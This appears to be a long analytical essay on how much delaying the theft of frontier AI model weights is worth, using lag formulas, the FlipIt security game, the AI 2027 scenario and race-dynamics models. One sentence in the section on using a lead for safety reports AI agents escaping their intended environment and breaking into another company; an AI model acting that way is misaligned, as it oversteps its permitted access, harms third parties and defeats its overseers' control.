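Whether the thief can switch to a newer model depends on which stage of the theft the measure slows down. If the thief spends the extra three months trying to get in, it can take the newest model once inside. If it spends them copying a model it chose at the start, it must either finish copying that ageing model or start again with a newer one. The fixed-target formula therefore suits limits on outgoing data better than it suits stronger barriers to entry.

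### A single theft of the newest model

Suppose a thief will succeed exactly once and takes a model the developer has just completed. In the base case, that theft is worth 22.5 point-months. If a measure delays the theft by three months, the thief gets a model that is 3.75 points better, but the thief's own baseline has risen by the same amount. The stolen model still leads that baseline by 7.5 points on the first day of use, and the thief still gains 22.5 point-months, starting three months later.

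Delaying a theft has some value if later harm counts for less. At a discount rate of 2% a month, a three-month delay saves about 6% of the total (1 − 0.98³), or 1.3 point-months, compared with 16.9 for a fixed target. But if the stakes weight grows 5% a month after discounting, the delayed theft does about 16% more damage (1.05³ = 1.16), and the developer would have been better off losing the earlier model. A rising pace of progress has a similar effect, because a seven-month lag then spans more points with each passing month.

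### Holding out until prevention is possible

Delay regains its value if it pushes the theft past a date when the developer can prevent it altogether. One such date is the end of a top-priority upgrade, which Dean estimates would take 12 months. If a measure delays theft by three months, a theft that would have succeeded in month 10 of the upgrade fails, and the developer saves all 22.5 point-months. But one that would have succeeded in month 8 still succeeds in month 11, so the measure saves nothing.

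If the theft was equally likely to happen at any time during the 12 months, a three-month delay has a 25% chance of pushing it past the end of that period, so the expected saving is 5.6 point-months. Finishing the upgrade three months early would save the same amount. Each month of delay is worth the same 1.9 point-months, unlike with a fixed target. Growing stakes reduce the saving but do not turn it into a loss. If they grow by 5% a month after discounting, the expected saving falls from 25% of the total to 20%.

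The thief may also choose when to steal. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, Chinese intelligence thinks in mid-2026 that it can steal model weights from OpenBrain, a leading American company, "perhaps only once". China's leaders wonder whether to take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain improving its security first. Russia later waits too long and fails.

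Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, give a model of this choice. An attacker has one way into a target and learns the current stakes at the start of each period. *Stealth* (S) is the probability that the way in still works next period if the attacker uses it now. *Persistence* (P) is the probability that it still works if the attacker leaves it alone. The best policy is to wait until the stakes reach some threshold T. The value of the way in is then

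V = q × G / [(1 − dP) + q × d(P − S)]

where q is the probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, G is the average gain when they do, and d is the discount factor.

S is zero for a way in that works only once. Suppose the stakes in each period are the roll of a die and d is 0.9, as in one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples. If unused access never disappears, the attacker should wait for a 5 or a 6, and the access is worth 4.6. If unused access has only a 40% chance of lasting another period, the attacker should use it on any roll except a 1, and it is worth 3.5.

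A developer who is visibly tightening security may therefore provoke an earlier theft, but of a less valuable model. A delay also has no effect on a thief who was going to wait anyway. If the thief plans to steal a model due in six months, a measure that keeps it out for the next three makes no difference.

### Every generation at risk

A thief with more than one chance to steal can replace an old stolen model with a newer one. One way to value a delay in this case is to estimate how far behind the frontier the thief is on average. Suppose the thief steals each generation with probability p, independently of the others, and always uses the newest copy it has.

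At any moment, the thief can be using only models that the developer completed at least D + a months ago. This puts the thief D + a months behind on average even if it steals every generation. It is further behind if it missed the latest of those models. The probability that it missed exactly k in a row is p(1 − p)^k, so the average number missed is (1 − p)/p. Each miss costs s months, which gives

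average lag = D + a + s(1 − p)/p

With a theft chance of 0.5, a delay of 1 month and the other inputs at their base-case values, the average lag is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 months. But this average includes cases where the stolen model is more than seven months behind the frontier, in which the thief would do better with its own models. The lag in each case therefore needs to be capped at the baseline lag L.

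| Generations missed in a row | Chance | Lag with a 1-month delay (months) | Lag with a 3-month delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| One | 25% | 4 | 6 |
| Two | 12.5% | 6 | 7 (capped) |
| Three or more | 12.5% | 7 (capped) | 7 (capped) |
| Average | | 3.6 | 5.25 |

Communications engineers use similar calculations for sensors that send updates over a network. They call the time since the sensor took the latest reading to arrive the *age of information*. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, give a general formula for its average:

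average age = (E[YT] + E[Y²]/2) / E[Y]

Y is the time between updates, T is the time an update takes to arrive, and E means the average. For the thief, Y is the time between one stolen generation and the next, and T is D + a. In the example before capping, Y averages 4 months and Y² averages 24, so the thief's model is 2 + 3 = 5 months old on average. The frontier model is 1 month old on average, because a new one arrives every two months, so the difference is 4 months, as before.

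Each extra month of average lag reduces the thief's average lead over its baseline by 1.25 points. A thief that lags by 3.6 months instead of 7 gains an average of 4.2 points, or about 51 point-months over a year. Raising the delay from 1 month to 3 cuts that gain to 26 point-months a year. Two extra months of delay can therefore be worth more against a repeat thief than three months against a thief who wants a single model, even though the repeat thief can keep replacing its copies.

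Repeated theft also makes the returns to delay diminish more slowly. For a fixed target, the first month of delay removes 11 times as much as the sixth. With repeated theft, the first month adds 0.9 months to the average lag and the sixth adds 0.5. If the thief stole every generation, all six months would be worth the same, because each would keep the thief one month further from the frontier. The saturation point is still six months.

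### Delay or prevention

A developer might instead spend its money making each theft less likely to succeed. Halving the theft chance to 0.25, with the delay left at 1 month, raises the average lag from 3.6 months to 5.05. Adding two months of delay, with the theft chance left at 0.5, raises it to 5.25, so the two improvements are worth nearly the same in the base case. The comparison depends on the generation spacing, as the next table shows. The pace is 1.25 points a month in every row.

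| Generation spacing (months) | Average lag at first (months) | Gain from two more months of delay | Gain from halving the theft chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 (base case) | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 1.3 |

Without the cap, two more months of delay would always add two months to the lag. Halving the theft chance would add s/p months, which is 2, 4 or 8 in the three rows. That equals the gain from delay at the shortest spacing and is four times as large at the longest. The cap limits these gains because a thief seven months behind uses its own models and cannot fall any further behind.

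When spacing is short, a thief that misses one model soon gets another chance, so it is nearly always close enough to the frontier for a delay to set it back by the full two months. When spacing is four months, a single miss leaves the thief six months behind, and it can lose only one more month before reaching the cap. Half of the time it has missed at least one model, so much of the extra delay has no effect. The cap also limits the value of prevention. At long spacing, the extra misses would set the thief back a long way, but most of that setback falls beyond the cap, so the value of prevention hardly changes from row to row.

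Continuous training would favour delay even more. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates the weights of its next model, Agent-2, every day. If the spacing is close to zero and each day brings an independent chance of theft, the term s(1 − p)/p almost disappears, and the thief's lag is about D + a. Halving the theft chance would then delay the thief by only a day or two. But a thief who fails on Monday because it has no way in will probably fail on Tuesday for the same reason, so treating each day as independent exaggerates this result.

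### Runs of thefts

A thief who has recruited an administrator, or hidden software in the developer's network, can steal one generation after another until someone discovers the access. Successful thefts therefore cluster, as do failures. In the following table, the overall share of generations stolen stays at one half, and only the order of successes and failures changes.

| Which generations the thief steals | Average lag with a 1-month delay | Average lag with a 3-month delay | Gain from the extra delay |
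|---|---|---|---|
| Every second one | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Each with an independent chance of one half | 3.6 | 5.25 | 1.6 |
| Six in a row, then none of the next six | 4.2 | 5.4 | 1.25 |
| All for several years, then none for as long | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

When thefts come in clusters, the thief is further behind on average. During a run of thefts, the thief replaces each stolen model after two months, but between runs its newest copy ages until it is worthless. Extra delay matters less because it only affects the thief while the thief has a model worth using. In the last row, halving the share of time the thief has access would add 1.25 months to the lag, slightly more than the extra delay does. Lasting access therefore makes finding and removing intruders more valuable relative to adding delay.

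Lasting access probably also increases the number of thefts, so the table shouldn't reassure a developer. *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) cites an estimate that successful attacks went undetected for more than 200 days on average. That figure is a decade old, but in 200 days a thief could steal three generations of models released at the base-case spacing.

Lasting access also weakens any measure that mainly slows entry. Such a measure delays the first theft in a run but not the later ones, because the thief is already inside. A limit on outgoing data delays every theft in the run.

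### Discovery and limited manpower

The chance of theft may also fall after a success, because a developer who discovers the theft will tighten security. Axelrod and Iliev use Stealth, S, for the probability that a thief's access survives each use. If the thief uses its access at every opportunity, the expected number of thefts is 1/(1 − S), which is one at a Stealth of zero, two at 0.5 and ten at 0.9. As Stealth rises from zero towards one, the single theft becomes an endless series, and the value of a delay rises from almost nothing to about what it is in the lag calculation.

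A thief can make a theft harder to detect by taking longer. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents take about 4% of Agent-2's weights from each of roughly 25 servers and finish in under two hours, but a monitoring system notices the transfer. Copying slowly enough to escape notice might take months. The thief therefore partly decides how long the delay lasts, and a thief who expects only one more chance has little reason to be patient.

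Slow copying gives the developer more time to catch the thief. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance each month of finding the intruder before the copy is complete. Two more months of delay would then also cut the chance of theft from 50% to about 40% (0.5 × 0.9²). The average lag would rise from 3.6 months to 5.5. Counting only the added delay would give 5.25 months and understate the measure's benefit.

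The formula assumes that the thief can work on several models at once. If theft is delayed by three months and a new model appears every two, the thief must start on the second model before it has finished with the first. A state can run many operations against different targets, but it may have only one insider or one hidden connection at a particular developer. If it can run only one operation at a time there, it has to skip every second generation, and its average lag is 6 months instead of 5.25. Extending the delay from 1 month to 3 adds 2.4 months to this thief's lag, compared with 1.4 months from halving the chance of theft.

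### The FlipIt game

Security researchers have studied repeated break-ins with a game that has some of the same features. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a defender and an attacker competing for one resource, such as a password or a computer. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, and neither finds out what the other has done until making its own move. A player's payoff is the share of time it controls the resource, minus the average cost of its moves.

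In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals and choose their starting times at random. Suppose the defender changes a password every month and the attacker steals it every two months. The attacker then gets the password in every other month and on average holds it for half of that month, so the attacker is in control 25% of the time.

The attacker gives up if the defender moves often enough. An attack wins control for at most half of the defender's interval on average, so it is not worthwhile if it costs more than that much control is worth. Suppose an attack costs as much as two months of control are worth, and a password change costs the defender as much as one month. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own rate, the defender moves every four months and the attacker every eight. The attacker is in control a quarter of the time, but its attacks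 cost as much as that control is worth. If the defender moved any more often, the attacker would do best to stop.

van Dijk and colleagues also prove that regular moves are better than irregular ones. For a player who moves at a fixed average rate, even spacing with a random start beats any schedule that draws each interval independently from the same probability distribution, provided the opponent also follows a regular or random schedule of this kind. Irregular schedules waste moves by bunching some together and leaving long gaps elsewhere, much as clustered thefts leave the thief further behind.

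Regular moves become a weakness if the attacker can learn when the defender last moved, because the attacker can then strike just after each move and keep control almost all the time. Against such an attacker, *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) recommends moving at random intervals, or so often that attacking is never worthwhile. Moving that often in the example above would mean changing the password more than once every two months instead of once every four. The paper also recommends making attacks harder, for instance by splitting a secret across several servers so that the attacker has to break into all of them.

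The idea of a defender's move that takes back what a thief has gained fits access to the developer's machines much better than it fits new generations of AI models. A new generation does resemble such a move, because it takes the lead back from a thief who has copied the previous one.

| Feature of FlipIt | Access to the machines | Successive models |
|---|---|---|
| The players compete for | Passwords, keys and servers | The newest model |
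| The defender moves by | Changing passwords or rebuilding servers | Completing a new generation |
| The move leaves the attacker with | Little, unless it has a hidden way back | A working copy of the old model |
| The defender decides when to move according to | The cost of a reset and the risk of intrusion | Research, computing power and competition |
| The attacker takes control | When it breaks in | After the delay and the absorption time |

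The biggest difference is that old stolen models stay useful. In FlipIt, the attacker gains only while it controls the resource, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025), a later extension, keeps the rule that no player can control only part of the resource. In the example with a one-month delay, the thief needs two months to obtain and absorb a model, and by then the developer has finished the next one. The thief therefore never gets to use the newest model, so its payoff under FlipIt would be zero before costs. Yet it is on average 4.2 points better off than it would have been without stealing. The developer also loses no control, since it can keep using a model after someone has copied it.

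Later versions of the game remove some of these limits. In Farhang and Grossklags's version, the defender cannot undo leaks that have already happened, and the attacker keeps part of its foothold after a reset. Both points apply to weights. If a developer rebuilds its servers after a thief has copied half of a model, the thief keeps that half and needs only the rest when it gets back in. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources. According to *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), one variant of *FlipThem* requires the attacker to take all the resources, which resembles the situation when a developer keeps its weights and code on separate machines. The other variant requires the attacker to take only one. Neither variant describes a series of models in which each new theft reduces the value of the previous one.

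For valuing a delay, FlipIt is most useful for deciding how often to reset passwords and rebuild servers. The lag formula can account for those resets through their effect on the delay and the chance of theft.

### How many thefts in *AI 2027*?

People disagreed about the number of thefts in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, China is about six months behind when it steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The US government then helps OpenBrain improve its security, and China never steals the later models, Agent-3 and Agent-4.

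AI 2027 treats whether China would steal another model as a toss-up. It describes a second theft as very plausible, but gives two main reasons for stopping at one. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder and slower. China was also only two to three months behind for the rest of 2027, so another stolen model would add too little to justify the effort.

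In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain adds delay by closing many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, so a theft like the last one would now take over three months. This would not protect the model against the largest state operations, but US intelligence agencies are confident that they would at least see one coming.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the scenario before its release, expected at least one more theft. He guessed that China would again obtain the gains from reinforcement learning, and probably the full weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4 too. He had become less optimistic about limits on outgoing data because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves might be able to compress the files more than he had thought. He still considered a single theft plausible, though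 less likely.

The triangle helps separate the two arguments. At the base-case pace and absorption time, a theft is worth 15.6 point-months to a thief six months behind, but only 2.5 to one three months behind. The baseline has to include what China gained from Agent-2, because we are measuring how much another theft would add. This supports the authors' view that the second theft would be worth much less than the first.

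However, a three-month lag is small only if progress is slow. In the scenario, AI makes overall progress about five times as fast by June 2027. At five times the base-case pace, the second theft would be worth 12.5 point-months, not far below what the first is worth at the base-case pace. The second reason given is therefore weak under the scenario's own assumptions.

Their first reason is stronger. A limit on outgoing data slows the copying of a chosen file, so the thief cannot simply switch to a newer model at the end. If copying takes more than three months and China is at most three months behind, the copy is obsolete when it arrives, however fast progress is. But this holds only if the file stays large. If 10 terabytes take three months, a model compressed to 2 terabytes would take 18 days, and the thief would keep about half of the 12.5 point-months.

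The lag formula doesn't help much in estimating how many thefts to expect here, because it gives an average over many generations of models. This scenario has only three main models before security becomes very good in December 2027, so each theft changes the fraction stolen by a third. It would be better to work out the value of each possible sequence of thefts and weight it by its probability.

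## Weighting the gap by what is at stake

Multiplying point-months by the stakes weight, w, gives a measure of harm. If a government would pay $1 million to deny a rival one point-month, the three-month delay in the base case is worth $16.9 million to it. At $10 million a point-month, the delay is worth $169 million.

That price is a political judgement. The weight w can also vary with time and with the size of the thief's lead, which changes how much of the harm a delay prevents. The table shows the base case under five weights, in weighted point-months. The weights that change over time equal 1 in month 0, and the convex weight equals 1 for a 5-point lead.

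| Weight | Formula for w | Harm from immediate theft | Removed by a three-month delay | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 75% |
| Discounted by 2% a month | e^(−0.02t) | 21.2 | 16.1 | 76% |
| Doubling every five months | 2^(t/5) | 34.8 | 23.5 | 68% |
| Proportional to the lead (convex harm) | gain/5 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 88% |
| Threshold of 2.5 points | 1 for larger leads, 0 for smaller ones | 20.0 | 16.9 | 84% |

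For a single theft of a fixed model, the choice matters less than the baseline lag. Increasing the lag from 7 to 14 months lowered the share removed from 75% to 41%.

### Stakes that change over time

Discount rates in this field vary widely. Gan's (2026) model of competing AI companies, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses 0.25% a month, while Commey uses about 3%. Neither rate changes the value of the delay by more than 7%, because the thief's whole advantage ends within seven months.

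Rising stakes have a larger effect. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* puts the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity capabilities at five months. A stolen copy doesn't improve, but it could still become more dangerous if companies handed more of their systems to AI agents, or if relations between the two countries got worse. If the stakes doubled every five months, the delay would be worth 39% more than with a constant weight, but it would remove a smaller share of the harm, because it covers the earliest months, when the stakes are lowest.

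If a thief takes the newest model whenever they break in, rising stakes count against delay, as before. At this rate, a theft three months later would be 52% more harmful (2^(3/5) = 1.52).

Stakes can also jump for a short time. Suppose a military crisis makes every point ten times as important for one month. If the crisis runs from month 2 to month 3, the three-month delay removes 92% of the harm. If it runs from month 5 to month 6, the delay removes only 43%, because the thief has the model by then with or without the delay.

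### Large leads and dangerous thresholds

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a two-year lead in superintelligence could have very different consequences from a two-month lead. He compared a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition won the ground campaign of the Gulf War in 100 hours. If he is right, harm grows more than proportionally with the gap (it is convex).

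If harm is proportional to the lead raised to the power k, the share of it that a delay removes is

1 − (1 − D/(L − a))^(k + 1)

Setting k to 1 gives the basic formula. Raising k from 2 to 3 increases the share of harm removed by a three-month delay from 88% to 94%. Convex harm also makes the result more sensitive to the baseline lag. Raising the lag from 7 months to 13 would make an immediate theft four times as harmful at k = 1, but eight times as harmful at k = 2.

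The harm from a theft may depend on how capable the thief's AI becomes, as well as on the size of the lead. Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* asks "who cares if GPT-4 weights are stolen", because it considers protecting the far more powerful models to come more important. In a paper on international security, OpenAI lists "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" among the features of AI that matter most. Its example is AI that speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Better sensors might have little effect on deterrence until they could reliably find submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and then have a large one.

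The next table assumes that only one such ability matters and shows how many months the thief has it solely because of the theft.

| Capability needed for the dangerous ability | Month the thief's own models reach it | Months gained by immediate theft | Months removed by a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than the stolen model's | After month 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The same as the stolen model's | 7 | 6 | 3 |
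| 2.5 points lower | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 points lower | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 points lower | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When there is a threshold, security is therefore valuable mainly for the few generations of models that first cross it. Delaying the theft of an earlier model achieves nothing, and delaying the theft of a much later one achieves little because by then the thief's own models will have crossed the threshold too. A developer seldom knows in advance which generations will cross it first.

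Gan uses a smoother version of this idea in a model of the risk of losing control of AI. Gan assumes that each unit of progress adds nine times as much risk at the end of the period studied, when AI surpasses human scientists, as at the beginning, when it can automate machine-learning engineering. Under these scenario assumptions, a developer would want its strongest security in place for the last few models.

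### When the stolen model speeds up research

None of these weights accounts for the possibility that a stolen model speeds up the thief's own research. Banerjee thinks the fivefold speed-up in the earlier example would make it much easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. The following formula extends the earlier 20% example to a speed-up of any size.

Let m be the speed-up factor and U the number of months for which the copy is better than anything the thief would otherwise have. U is L − a − D, so in the base case it is six months without a delay and three with one. The speed-up ends in month 7, when the thief's side would have had an equally useful model anyway. By then its models are (m − 1)gU points better than they would have been without the theft. If that lead lasts for another H months, the total gain is

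(gU²/2) × (m − 1 + 1/m) + (m − 1)gUH

The first term covers the time up to month 7, when the thief uses the better of the copy and its own models. The second term covers the lead that remains afterwards. When m is 1, the formula reduces to the basic triangle. The table sets H at 12 months.

| Research speed-up (m) | Lead remaining in month 7 after immediate theft (points) | Gain from immediate theft (point-months) | Removed by a three-month delay | Compared with the basic formula |
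|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0 | 22.5 | 16.9 | Same |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 41.3 | 26.4 | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 71.3 | 42.2 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 7.5 | 123.8 | 70.3 | 4.2 times |
| 5 | 30 | 454.5 | 250.9 | 14.9 times |

With even a modest speed-up, the basic formula gives a serious underestimate. With a fivefold speed-up, the thief's side ends up 30 points ahead of where it would have been, which is more than the frontier gained between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. However, the delay then removes only 55% of the gain, compared with 75% when there is no speed-up.

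A thief is unlikely to get the full fivefold effect. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimates that having 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would make progress only 25 times faster, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A thief with fewer chips would hit that limit sooner. The developer would also have had the model first, so an equal speed-up for both would not be enough to put the thief ahead. *Situational Awareness* suggests that a thief could get ahead by taking fewer precautions, which might let it do the same research faster.

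The 12 months are also a guess. In Gan's model, a follower closes about 10.6% of its gap with the leader each month by learning from the leader's work. A follower that has moved closer has less to learn, so any extra progress it made with a stolen model fades by the same 10.6% a month. This is equivalent to keeping all of that extra progress for about 9.4 months. With a speed-up of 1.5, the value of the delay would be 37.3 point-months instead of 42.2.

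The discount rate hardly mattered when the thief's advantage ended in month 7, but it would largely determine the answer if the lead never faded. With a speed-up of 1.5, the three-month delay cuts the lasting lead by 1.9 points. Counted from month 7, a permanent lead of that size is worth about 94 point-months at a discount rate of 2% a month and 750 at 0.25%.

### Whether a faster leader stays ahead

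Faster research may not keep a leader ahead, because a follower that obtains the leader's best model can use it to build the next one without paying for the earlier models. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues more generally that AI knowledge leaks so fast that a leader often helps its competitors advance. OpenAI kept the methods behind its first reasoning model, o1, largely secret, but the model's release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI systems would secure a permanent lead. They expect diminishing returns, and they expect hardware and electricity to eventually impose the tightest limits.

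Anthropic takes the opposite view. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, and this effect should strengthen as models do more of the research. A company with a large lead in computing power would then pull further ahead.

The value of a delay depends on how followers catch up. If they mostly do it by reading papers, hiring researchers and copying products, a stolen model gives them a shorter-lived advantage, so delaying the theft is worth less. But Arbel and Tokson include espionage among the leaks. To the extent that followers catch up by stealing weights, a leader's advantage is short-lived because security is weak, and better security would prolong it.

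### What a longer lead is for

A common argument for better security is that every month of lead gives people more time to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner describes "cashing in" part of a lead, for example by pausing for six months during very fast progress or by moving much of a company's computing power to safety research. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends extending America's lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. Among other steps, it proposes government guidelines for protecting model weights.

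In Gan's model, the benefit of a longer lead depends largely on how the leader uses it. If the leader pauses for 12 months while the follower keeps going, the probability of a global catastrophe is 29%, compared with 80% if both race. Halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge reaches the follower, a rough stand-in for protecting research methods, lowers the 29% risk by 4.4 percentage points if the pause stays at 12 months, and by a further 6.9 points if the leader extends the pause to about 15 months. Roughly 60% of the benefit therefore comes from the longer pause. The risk levels depend on a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, so this split is more informative than the totals.

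Companies may not use their lead for safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan in which a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months uses most of it for safety. The plan's writers expect something "much less reasonable" in practice. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* likewise treats using the whole American lead for safety as an optimistic case. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, does not limit how fast they develop AI.

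Some evidence points the other way. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause after an accident shows that a company can stop, but it is weaker evidence that a company would deliberately give up a lead.

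The best reply to the sceptics is that defenders can use the extra time even if the developer never slows down. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software. With the model's help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Suppose a stolen model can find flaws in widely used software that the thief's own models could not find until month 7. Defenders with access to the same model need until month 4 to fix the flaws. A thief who starts using the copy in month 1 has three months to exploit them, while one delayed by three months has no time to do so. If the defenders have no access and fix nothing, the theft gives the thief six extra months to exploit the flaws without the delay and three with it. The delay therefore prevents all of the harm from the theft if defenders have access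 and half if they don't, so a developer can make security more valuable by giving defenders early access.

### How better security could make a race worse

Weight security could also encourage countries to race. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that security makes winning a race more valuable and losing one worse, because the loser can't steal the winner's model. The post presents this as a plausible side effect and doesn't claim that security does more harm than good.

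The AI2040 roadmap argues that if China's progress depended mostly on leaked American models and methods, American companies could slow down and keep almost all of their lead, because China would slow down with them. If good security stopped the leaks, they would need to watch China's own pace. However, stopping the leaks wouldn't speed up China's own research. In Gan's model, halving the flow of knowledge lengthens the time a paused leader stays ahead from 12 months to about 15. Better security therefore gives the leader more room to slow down, even if it also gives it more reason to race.

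A rival that falls further behind may take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' positions in a simulated race affected how often they chose unsafe development. They chose it less often when they personally faced a high maximum risk. The finding comes from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so it is only suggestive evidence of how governments would behave.

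A close race also puts pressure on companies and governments. Anthropic argues that companies would release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that this fear could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. A theft that closes the gap could frighten the leader, while a failed theft leaves the rival worried. Which reaction would be more dangerous probably depends on which side is more cautious to begin with.

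Secrecy also makes agreements to slow down harder to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a company's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model. The longer deployment takes, the larger the hidden lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Theft can reveal such a lead, so good security may remove a crude form of monitoring. Inspections agreed by both sides could monitor progress better, without giving the rival a working model.

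Gan's figures give a rough estimate of how likely better security would have to be to provoke a race before it did more harm than good. If the leader keeps to a 12-month pause, better protection reduces the catastrophe risk by 4.4 percentage points. If better protection led the leader to race instead, the risk would be about 55 points higher than with the protected pause, so an 8% chance of provoking a race would cancel the benefit. If the leader would otherwise have used the protection to pause for longer, the break-even chance is 18%. Both break-even figures are slightly too low, because better protection would also make a race somewhat less risky.

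The calculation also works in the other direction. If the leader would otherwise race, and better security raised the chance of a pause by 8 percentage points, that alone would reduce the risk by about 4.4 points. Small effects on the leader's behaviour can therefore matter as much as the direct effect of slowing the thief.

### Whose stakes count

A developer and a government can put very different weights on the same 16.9 point-months. Banerjee expects that a thief such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. An intelligence service that ran the model in secret would take no customers from the developer. A developer that counted only lost revenue would therefore set w close to zero for the thief that probably worries its government most. A Just Security article on distillation similarly distinguishes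 the harm to American companies from the government's interest in keeping advanced capabilities away from China's military.

Gan's model of competing companies shows how far private and shared interests can diverge over a related question, whether to slow down research. Three companies acting together would accept a month's delay in their own progress if it reduced the total risk of catastrophe, measured as a cumulative hazard, by 0.25 percentage points. A company that counted only its own third of the risk would require a reduction of 0.75 points, or 8.3 points once the race for commercial leadership is included. Security spending presents the same conflict, because the company pays for it and others get much of the benefit. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* warns that strong security is expensive and that companies are likely to abandon their current plans for it.

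A national government will usually put a positive weight on denying capability to a rival, which will weight the same denial negatively. If national advantage were all that mattered, the two weights could cancel out in a worldwide total. An argument that delay makes the world safer needs other support, such as evidence that the thief would use the model more dangerously, or that the developer or defenders would use the extra time well.

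Some people concerned with the world's safety do not want any country or company to have a large lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that an AI monopoly or oligopoly would be terrible and that other companies and countries should be able to catch up. IFP also warns that a company whose internal models are far better than anyone else's could gain dangerous economic or political power. If concentrated power is the main danger, extra capability in a rival's hands could have a negative w, in which case a delay would do harm.

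The best reply comes from Kokotajlo's own plan, which *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes. Under it, the United States and China would make a verified agreement that bans very rapid AI-driven progress, makes frontier research public and lets several countries reach similar capabilities. A theft also spreads capability, but secretly and to one recipient, with no agreement on how fast that recipient may develop the next model.

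## Testing the result and choosing between security measures

A developer has to choose its security measures while most of the inputs are uncertain. Varying the inputs shows which could change the decision. The test case is a thief who steals repeatedly. Existing defences delay each theft by one month, and a proposed measure would raise the delay to three months. With a theft chance of 0.5 and the other inputs at their base-case values, the measure adds 1.6 months to the thief's average lag behind the frontier. That removes 24.4 point-months a year, or 48% of what the thief gains by stealing. The stakes weight is 1 until the end of the section.

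### Ranges for the inputs

| Input | Low | Base | High | Where the low and high figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace (points a month) | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.4 | OpenAI's main models up to GPT-5.5; Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| Generation spacing (months) | 1.2 | 2 | 5.5 | All OpenAI releases; OpenAI's new base models only |
| Baseline lag (months) | 4 | 7 | 14 | Shortest and longest lags of Chinese models |
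| Absorption time (months) | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | A prepared agency; a thief who must first find chips |
| Existing delay (months) | 0 | 1 | 4 | A thief already inside; slow copying under close monitoring |
| Theft chance | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | A developer with strong security; a thief with lasting access |

The evidence is best for the pace and the baseline lag. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and the base case uses that pace. The three baseline lags are the minimum, average and maximum that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models.

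Nobody has published measurements of the last three inputs. The low theft chance comes from Dean's definition of a security level, which allows a 5% chance of theft within two months. Dean also reports a strong consensus among polled security professionals that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. That is little evidence about the chance for any one generation, because even a 10% chance per generation would give a 92% probability of at least one theft in 24 generations, or four years at the base-case spacing.

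### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes each input alone and ranks the inputs by how much the measure's value moves.

| Input changed | Value at the low figure (point-months a year) | Value at the high figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 19.5 | 46.8 | 27.3 |
| Theft chance | 3.6 | 30.0 | 26.4 |
| Baseline lag | 15.0 | 29.5 | 14.5 |
| Generation spacing | 27.7 | 15.0 | 12.7 |
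| Existing delay | 26.3 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| Absorption time | 25.8 | 15.0 | 10.8 |

Pace comes first but, as before, it cannot change which measure is better. A developer with time to investigate only one input should probably choose the chance of theft, because it can change that ranking.

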